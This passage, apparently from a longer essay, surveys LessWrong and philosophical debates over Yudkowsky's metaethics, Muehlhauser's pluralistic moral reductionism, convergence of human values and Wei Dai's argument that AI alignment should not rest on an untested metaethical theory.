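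"Water", the word Chappell used to explain Yudkowsky's theory, works differently. If people on a twin world called some other liquid in their rivers "water", nobody would think they disagreed with us about water. This contrast is a reason to doubt that "right" gets its reference the way "water" does. Horgan and Timmons also accuse naturalists like Jackson of being covert relativists who build human opinion into moral concepts, a charge close to the one Crossman and Roko made against Yudkowsky.

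Elliott and Isserow reply that whether two people disagree depends on what they believe, and that their sentences need not contradict each other. Suppose a match will start when it rains. Kano sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true, but she is plainly disagreeing with him. Similarly, Sonya believes there are usually weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and Kano believes there are not. They disagree about that whatever each means by "obligatory".

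This is a good defence of Jackson as long as Sonya and Kano mean the same thing by "reasons", though a critic could retell the story so that they mean different things by that word too. The defence helps Yudkowsky less. He denies that there is a "should" independent of every particular standard, so he cannot easily say that a human and a paperclip maximizer disagree about what there is most reason to do. He can say that they want incompatible things and would fight over them, but neither has to be mistaken about anything.

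### Muehlhauser's alternative

Muehlhauser thought Jackson was looking for a single definition where none exists. In *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, Albert and Barry argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says it does because by "sound" he means vibrations in the air, while Barry says it doesn't because he means an experience in a brain. They already agree about the tree and are only defending their definitions, Albert by pointing out that a microphone can record a sound in an empty room, and Barry by imagining aliens without ears who hear sounds in their heads.

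Muehlhauser believes that much of moral philosophy is a dispute over words. Some people use "good" for what produces the most pleasure, others for what accords with God's will or what their culture approves of, and many cannot say what they mean. Jackson has to decide which shared beliefs fix the word's meaning, and Muehlhauser expects the argument over that choice never to end. One commenter on *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* objected that the items on Muehlhauser's list are theories of the good, not definitions of "good". If so, two people can mean the same thing by "good" while holding different theories of what is good, and Jackson's search is not just a dispute over a word.

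Muehlhauser then made his own proposal in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011). He holds that people use moral words in several senses, and that we should translate each sense into factual terms and assess it separately. When someone asks what they ought to do, an "austere metaethicist" first asks what they mean by "ought". Muehlhauser imagines the neuroscientist Sam Harris asking whether religious totalitarianism or the northern European welfare state is better. If "better" means what tends to maximize the well-being of conscious creatures, the evidence favours the welfare state. He also imagines the theologian William Lane Craig asking whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, meaning by "ought" what a just and loving God approves of. Muehlhauser replies that there are no gods, so the definition doesn't refer to anything.

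Another of Muehlhauser's examples comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, who defines what is best as what a fully informed and rational agent would approve of if it counted everyone's interests equally. A forum commenter who thought Jackson very close to Yudkowsky also saw some similarity between Railton and Muehlhauser. But for Muehlhauser, Railton's definition is only one of the things a speaker might mean.

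Muehlhauser treats the is-ought gap in the same way. David Hume complained that writers slide from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Muehlhauser responds by asking what the "ought" translates to. "If you want to lose weight, you ought to eat fewer calories than you burn" becomes a prediction that eating less will make you more likely to get what you want. Other uses of "ought" need longer translations. One of these is close to Yudkowsky's account, since it refers to a complicated function that someone could compute by extrapolating the motivations in the speaker's brain. Muehlhauser concludes that an "ought" either refers in the end to the world of mathematics and physics, so that there is no gap, or refers to nothing. He acknowledges that this assumes reductionism. Someone who believes in irreducible moral facts will reject that assumption. Wei Dai,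 who does not oppose reductionism, doubted that every use of "ought" could be translated.

Muehlhauser didn't think austere metaethics was enough. His character Alex wants to do what is right but isn't sure what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist tells her that she hasn't asked a coherent question. An "empathic metaethicist" would help her decode the mental processes behind the question and then answer it. Muehlhauser suspects that the definitions people offer never match what they mean, which matters a lot if someone plans to remake the world according to what people say they want. Decoding what people mean is very close to Yudkowsky's task, and Muehlhauser had no method for doing it. He promised a first look in his next few posts, but more than two years later he wrote that he still hadn't explored these issues in his series.

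### Are people only using words differently?

A new commenter called asr objected that people routinely disagree about whether an act is moral, discuss it and change their minds without changing their definitions or even having clear ones. Asr's examples were Americans who turned against slavery in the nineteenth century and official racism in the twentieth. Muehlhauser agreed that few speakers have a definition in mind. He asks for one when somebody wants to know what they ought to do, because he thinks nobody can answer until the question is clear. Asr still objected that courts have to work with phrases such as "unconscionable contract", and that rewriting the law without them would be enormously difficult and of little use. Muehlhauser had left "well-being" unexplained for lack of space, and asr wanted to see one hard question translated far enough to show that the process works.

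Another participant defended Muehlhauser by pointing out that people's values partly overlap. Opponents of abortion often argue that an embryo is a distinct human organism. This can sway a listener who values all human organisms, but not one who cares only about sentience. The explanation is good because it correctly predicts that moral arguments will sometimes work and sometimes fail, but it doesn't explain why people whose values differ still think they are contradicting each other.

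Someone else doubted the comparison with sound because Albert and Barry can each keep their own sense of the word, while the law must either allow gay marriage or forbid it. A defender answered that gay marriage could be wrong in the sense of "prohibited by the Bible" and right in the sense of "no obstacle to satisfying people's preferences". This answer is consistent, but a legislator would still have to decide how to vote.

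In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, posted eight days after Muehlhauser's article, Will Sawin made the related argument that some statements about what should be done cannot be reduced by definition to statements about the physical world. A person who has translated every sense of "ought" still has to decide what to do, and in Sawin's view "ought" is the word for that question. Muehlhauser's position implies that an "ought" that cannot be translated refers to nothing. Yudkowsky tries to avoid both conclusions with his fixed question, which has a factual answer but does not depend on any definition the speaker chooses.

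### Whether human values converge

Muehlhauser's and Jackson's views are closer than they first appear. If folk morality matures into several different theories, Jackson too ends up with several senses of "right". If everyone's values became alike under idealization, an empathic metaethicist would give everyone the same answer. They differ mostly in what they expect, since Jackson assumes convergence while Muehlhauser prepares for variety. Yudkowsky falls between them, as he hopes for a large overlap among human values.

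In Hallquist's thread in October 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky had successfully argued that something like moral realism is possible in a reductionist universe. But Yudkowsky also seemed to be saying that it is true, and Muehlhauser could find no argument for that. It would be true if, for example, people's values converged strongly once they had better information and enough time to work out their contradictions.

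Hallquist suggested that the argument for convergence was in Yudkowsky's post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Yudkowsky argues there that complex mental machinery must be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species, because a mechanism that needs many genes cannot evolve unless most of those genes are already common. Muehlhauser considered this "more like a hand-wave" than an argument for convergence. He listed nine philosophical and related works that are pessimistic about convergence and could think of only one that is optimistic, a 1994 book by Michael Smith. Smith holds that fully rational people would come to agree in what they want.

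The count proves little because, as Ishaan noted, some of the nine are about rational agents in general, and Yudkowsky already accepts that such agents need not converge. Ishaan thought that whether humans would converge was an empirical question. If a culture that practised human sacrifice had modern wealth and knowledge, would its morality drift towards ours without outside pressure? Ishaan doubted that humans would converge completely, and mentioned ordinary people who want revenge or care about purity. Another commenter, Moss_Piglet, brought up psychopaths, about one percent of the population, and said there was evidence that psychopathy is a stable evolutionary strategy rather than a malfunction. If that is right, Yudkowsky can't exclude psychopaths by limiting his claim to people with intact brains.

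Shared evolution is better evidence for common machinery than for common conclusions. All humans can learn a language, for example, but they speak thousands of different ones. Yudkowsky had also conceded to Ord that the order in which people hear arguments might change the values they end up with. Two people with identical machinery could therefore end up with different values. An idealization that covered every order might make their values converge, but nobody in these discussions showed that it would.

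## Why does Wei Dai think the question should stay open?

Yudkowsky regarded his own answer as settled. In a LessWrong comment he wrote "take metaethics, a solved problem", and asked what the odds were that someone who still found it a deep mystery could write an AI that would come up with the correct metaethics. He had once believed in a similar plan himself. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, a 2008 post, he recalls thinking that a generic superintelligence would be bound to work out what was right. He had avoided thinking too hard about where the machine would get its procedure for discovering morality if he could not write one.

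Yudkowsky took the same position with Muehlhauser, who hoped to answer the open questions of metaethics within fifteen years. Yudkowsky told him that he had already resolved these confusions and written up the solution, though only some readers had understood it. He said the remaining task was to work out how to extract idealized values from "the giant mess that is a human mind", which he counted as a moral question rather than a metaethical one. Ord's hardest questions were about idealization, and if they belong to ethics, Yudkowsky can call metaethics finished while they stay open.

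Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor who has worked on cryptography and decision theory, was not satisfied with the theory and caricatured it as a conversation. Alice asks Bob for the value of X, which neither of them can define. Bob suggests simulating a lot of very smart people and asking them. Alice likes the idea but still wants a definition, so Bob defines X as whatever the simulation outputs.

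This is unfair to Yudkowsky, who had rejected a similar summary from Ord. It is more accurate as a description of what he offers someone who asks what the fixed question contains.

Others in the discussion took the remark less seriously. One called it mistaken or hyperbolic, and would have said only that metaethics is clearly reducible, with many technical details to work out. Another thought the problem might really be solved, because the sequence's conclusion, that "right" names a fixed computation, was so modest. Dai expected a correct metaethics to set him thinking for years, as a few philosophical ideas, such as the Bayesian interpretation of probability, had done. That is weak evidence, since a correct answer could be dull. His stronger objection was that a complete theory should explain how morality differs from rationality.

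### Morality and rationality

Dai had raised this problem in 2010, in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. He considers a reasoning machine whose prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, covers only universes that a computer could simulate. Every other kind of universe gets a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the universe contained something no computer could simulate, the machine would never come to believe it, though a human might. Dai's intuition is that such a machine is defective, and that its inability to believe the truth doesn't make this an error only by human standards.

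On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximizer that is indifferent to killing makes no mistake, because it isn't asking the moral question. But Dai pointed out that "what is rational?" and "what is right?" are both "ought" questions, and that a machine built to maximize something would ignore our answers to either. He wanted to know why rationality seems objective when morality seems to depend on complicated details of human minds. In the comments he admitted that he sometimes suspected there was an objective morality that people had been too "philosophically incompetent" to find.

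One commenter saw no difference between rationality and morality to explain, since if moral agents are the ones that respond to moral arguments, rational agents are the ones that respond to arguments about rationality. In the later discussion of the "solved problem" remark, someone proposed that rationality has an outside test, whether agents achieve their goals, and that morality has none. Asked about minds that expect the future to be unlike the past, this participant answered that "the poor things are already dead". The test does separate the two subjects, but it shows only that nobody has a comparable way of discovering what to value. Dai claimed only that there might be something to discover.

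Dai doubted Muehlhauser's approach in 2011 for the same reason. He suspected that the moral "ought" might express a general notion of normativity, which also appears in questions like "what is the correct decision theory?", and he would not rule this out until someone explained what "correct" means there. He objected to assuming that an "ought" must refer either to the world of mathematics and physics or to nothing. He wanted to find out what people mean first, and then see whether reductionism holds. He also thought Muehlhauser had changed the subject from the meaning that philosophers intend when they argue about moral realism, which nobody has managed to state, to the different definitions of "morality" that people stipulate.

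Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said he had dissolved some debates but not the question people are really asking, though he doubted that humans share a concept of normativity. Another commenter thought intended meanings were irrelevant, because biologists worked out what Gregor Mendel's hereditary "factors" were by finding something that made sense of his laws, without studying what he had meant by the word. The example suits a word introduced to explain observations, but it is less clear what observations a theory of "ought" has to explain, apart from the judgments people already disagree about.

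### Whether morality is logical

Yudkowsky restated his view in December 2012 in *By Which It May Be Judged*. He held that meaningful statements are about physical things, what follows logically from something, or a mixture of the two. In his view, nobody will find fairness by searching through the universe's particles. Calling one act better than another means applying a particular ordering to them, and which act ranks higher is a logical fact, like the fact that 103 is prime.

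Dai responded later that month with *Morality Isn't Logical*. He agreed that one can use logic to study people's moral thinking, but pointed out that the same is true of literary criticism. He objected that moral reasoning itself lacks a guarantee that mathematics has. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they need not worry that someone will prove the opposite, but one moral argument often reverses another. Dai argued that, for all we know, a person reasoning about fairness is on a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

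Yudkowsky and Dai could both be right, because Yudkowsky was describing what moral claims are about and Dai was describing how people reach them. A question can have a definite answer that people have no reliable way of finding. But if moral arguments don't lead to any particular conclusion, Yudkowsky's question has no definite content either, which was the difficulty with Ord's Mary.

Dai pressed this point in an exchange about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on humanity's idealized values where those values agree. Yudkowsky said he had known when he wrote the proposal, which mentions the problem briefly, that the order of arguments or some tiny accident might change the result. Dai asked what a person should do if the AI reported that, for this reason, their extrapolated values did not cohere. He argued that unless Yudkowsky was sure the answer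 was "nothing" or had another answer, his account of "should" was at least incomplete. This is Dai's best argument against calling the problem solved, because it doesn't assume that morality is objective and relies on a possibility that Yudkowsky accepted.

### Six possibilities

In 2014 Dai set out the range of his uncertainty in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. He was asking what anyone should value, and left aside most debates about the meaning of ordinary moral language. In plain words, the possibilities are:

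1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Species that build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences, and paperclip maximizers are a minor presence.
2. There are such facts, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover them and find them motivating. That part is not in full control, so these beings end up with shared moral values alongside idiosyncratic ones.
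3. There are no facts about what everyone should value. There are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and vague moral intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of either kind, and people can only think about what they want until they make up their minds. But each person's reflection converges, so people can reasonably call the result their real values.
5. Even one person's reflection can end in different places, depending on the order of the arguments or on a cup of coffee beforehand. Only agents that are already rational have definite values.
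6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Dai placed Yudkowsky at 3, "or maybe 4". Yudkowsky says there are facts about what every mind should value, but that only humans are likely to discover and care about them. Dai uses "moral facts" only for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and be at least somewhat moved by, and Yudkowsky doesn't believe any of those exist. Dai hesitated between 3 and 4 because he didn't know whether Yudkowsky thought there was a correct way, for humans and aliens alike, to turn drives into preferences.

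The first person to reply, apparently Yudkowsky, accepted "3-4" on Dai's terminology but disputed the terminology. He called the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind a confusion between how facts strike us and what they are like, and he denied that a theory needs such facts to count as realist. Someone else noted that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate many versions of each person, which suggests he allowed for 5. That fits what he told Ord about the order of arguments. If reflection does turn out to diverge, his theory describes a world like 5, even if he hoped for something else.

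Several commenters criticized the list. One could not see how position 3 differed from position 4. Dai explained that under 3 a person could use a wrong method and settle on stable values that are wrong for them. The commenter replied that this seems to require facts about what each individual should value, and proposed adding that as a position between 2 and 3. Another pointed out that evolution might give most intelligent beings similar preferences without any normative facts. Dai's example for 6, that no decision theory does best in every situation, also looks too easy to satisfy, because for any decision theory one can imagine a world in which a powerful being destroys whoever uses it.

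The broadest complaint was that Dai had picked six hypotheses out of countless untestable ones. The critic would rather have asked how preferences arise, and whether the chess computer Deep Blue has any. A commenter with professional training in the subject replied that the six cover much of the logical space, and invited the critic to name two more. Someone else then suggested that no values are correct for all intelligent beings, but that there are facts about what humans should value. Dai called this a subdivision of hypothesis 4 or 5, so the list has no separate entry for this view, which Yudkowsky hoped was true. LessWrong writers were still linking to the list in June 2026.

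### Why it matters for AI

Yudkowsky once complained that Dai objected to anyone tackling certain philosophical problems when so much depended on the answers. Yudkowsky considered these problems simple in the end. Dai answered that he was afraid Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and think they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. The inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had also missed problems in their ideas that others later found.

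In the comments on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which he posted in November 2025, Dai gave two examples of what could go wrong. If moral realism is true, he wrote, there is no point in aligning an AI with human values, and its designers should build it to discover objective moral truths and follow them. But if realism is false, that design, which is roughly the plan Yudkowsky had given up, would be disastrous because the AI would be looking for something that does not exist.

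The second example is noncognitivism, the view that moral claims do not state facts. Dai takes it to imply that people cannot be wrong about their values. Designers who believed this would see no need for an AI to help people think about their values. If people can be wrong, they would then go without help they badly needed. Dai suspects that many researchers have chosen to leave out this help without noticing, because they ignore the question of how people should think about their values.

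Both examples are slightly oversimplified. Under the second of Dai's six possibilities, an AI aligned with idealized human values would get much of the objective morality right, so aligning it with humans would not be pointless. And someone who thinks that moral claims only express attitudes can still hold that people form attitudes out of ignorance and should reconsider them. The examples do establish the weaker claim Dai needs, that a design can be sensible on one theory and dangerous on another.

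*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues, more pessimistically, that AIs are less likely to be both aligned with humans and highly competent at philosophy. Its reason is that being good at alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of values, while the right attitude to metaethics at present is confusion or uncertainty.

### The argument of late 2025

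Around the same time, Dai listed what he saw as Yudkowsky's lasting harmful effects on AI safety. One was the plan to build a Friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one, which he said Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change. Another was the belief that metaethics is solved, which left decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem. He also blamed Yudkowsky for the idea that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs and that alignment researchers could solve the necessary problems along the way. Dai admitted that he had perhaps not argued hard enough against these ideas because he had benefited from them, since decision theory was already his subject. He compared AI companies without professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

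*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* takes its title from a rule among cryptographers, "don't roll your own crypto". As an intern at a large software company, Dai had to attack a random number generator that a confident colleague had invented for a product. He had no experience with this kind of work but soon broke the generator, and the colleague switched to an established algorithm. Cryptographers see confident designs fail so often that they learn to distrust their own confidence. Philosophers rarely learn this, because someone who is shown an unwelcome consequence of a theory can accept the consequence and keep the theory.

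In a footnote, Dai says he doesn't want people to stop inventing metaethical theories. He wants them not to be so confident in one that they would build highly consequential systems that depend on it. When asked what people should do instead, he offered four ideas:

- Design safety schemes that don't rely on controversial philosophy, and explain why each scheme would turn out acceptably under every metaethical position that people now find plausible.
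- Work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, in the hope of a breakthrough that everyone can accept after extensive review.
- If both look too hard, make this clear to company leaders, officials and the public, so that they don't accept a scheme with hidden philosophical assumptions.
- Support a pause or a stop to AI development.

One reader asked why it was all right to roll your own metaphilosophy. Dai replied that fewer people have worked on it, so an easy insight is more likely to remain, though he didn't think the chances were high. Dai has also written that morality is largely a status game, and that people avoid saying so because they would lose status. That would make it harder to convince everyone of any breakthrough. In 2012, Yudkowsky argued against handing such problems to an AI. He thought people who knew a procedure that reliably gave the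 right answer could probably work out the answer themselves with little computing power.

The most common objection to the cryptography comparison was that an engineer who gives up a homemade cipher can use a tested one, whereas no metaethical theory has passed that kind of testing. Dai had already acknowledged this in the post, and he replied that the comparison was about overconfidence. His reply preserves the warning but makes it much less useful in practice. Another commenter asked what people should do when they have to act and the established theories are no better than their own. Dai's answer would be to avoid having to act, which is why his list includes a pause.

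Others objected that LessWrong is more like the community of cryptographers than their customers, and that a field gets nothing new if its researchers stop inventing things. The footnote answers this objection as far as theorizing goes. A commenter who had once done some cryptography defended the comparison on different grounds. He or she argued that ethical theories mostly agree about everyday cases, so almost any of them will do there, but that their conclusions differ in strange, high-stakes cases such as computer minds, just as a weak cipher works until someone attacks it.

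Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who replied to Dai's list of harmful effects, thought he was underrating the opposite danger. She accepted that people often brush aside real puzzles, but she argued that every useful idea starts out half-baked, and that researchers who demand unassailable foundations at that stage will never make progress. She also expects the question "what is it to have a preference?" to have a fairly simple answer. What humans prefer is complicated in the way that the shape of Africa is complicated, but asking what a preference is resembles asking how continents form. If she is right, metaethics may be easier than its history suggests. Her argument supports working on theories, which Dai also wants, but it gives no reason to build an AI around one before others have tested it.

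Some AI systems might not need a metaethical theory. One participant suggested using AI for obvious goods, such as curing death, while people keep working on metaethics. Another remarked that Yudkowsky's more recent plans involve an AI with a narrow task, such as enforcing a ban on further AI development, which would need little ethics or metaethics. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, written partly in reply to an earlier post by Dai, discusses whether the problem can be separated from alignment. It notes that even giving every person a vote on ethics raises the questions of who counts as a person and what to do when people's answers depend on how they are asked.

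When somebody asked whether Yudkowsky had been wrong even to write about metaethics in 2008, Dai replied that Yudkowsky had been too confident in his theory. Dai also thought it was a bad plan to solve such problems on a deadline and then put the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers thought the answers were wrong. The questioner doubted that the philosophers' opinion deserved that much weight, since most people believe in God and Yudkowsky had taught his readers to reject widely held beliefs when the evidence was against them. But the questioner granted that being confident that almost everyone is wrong is different from being confident that one's own alternative is right.
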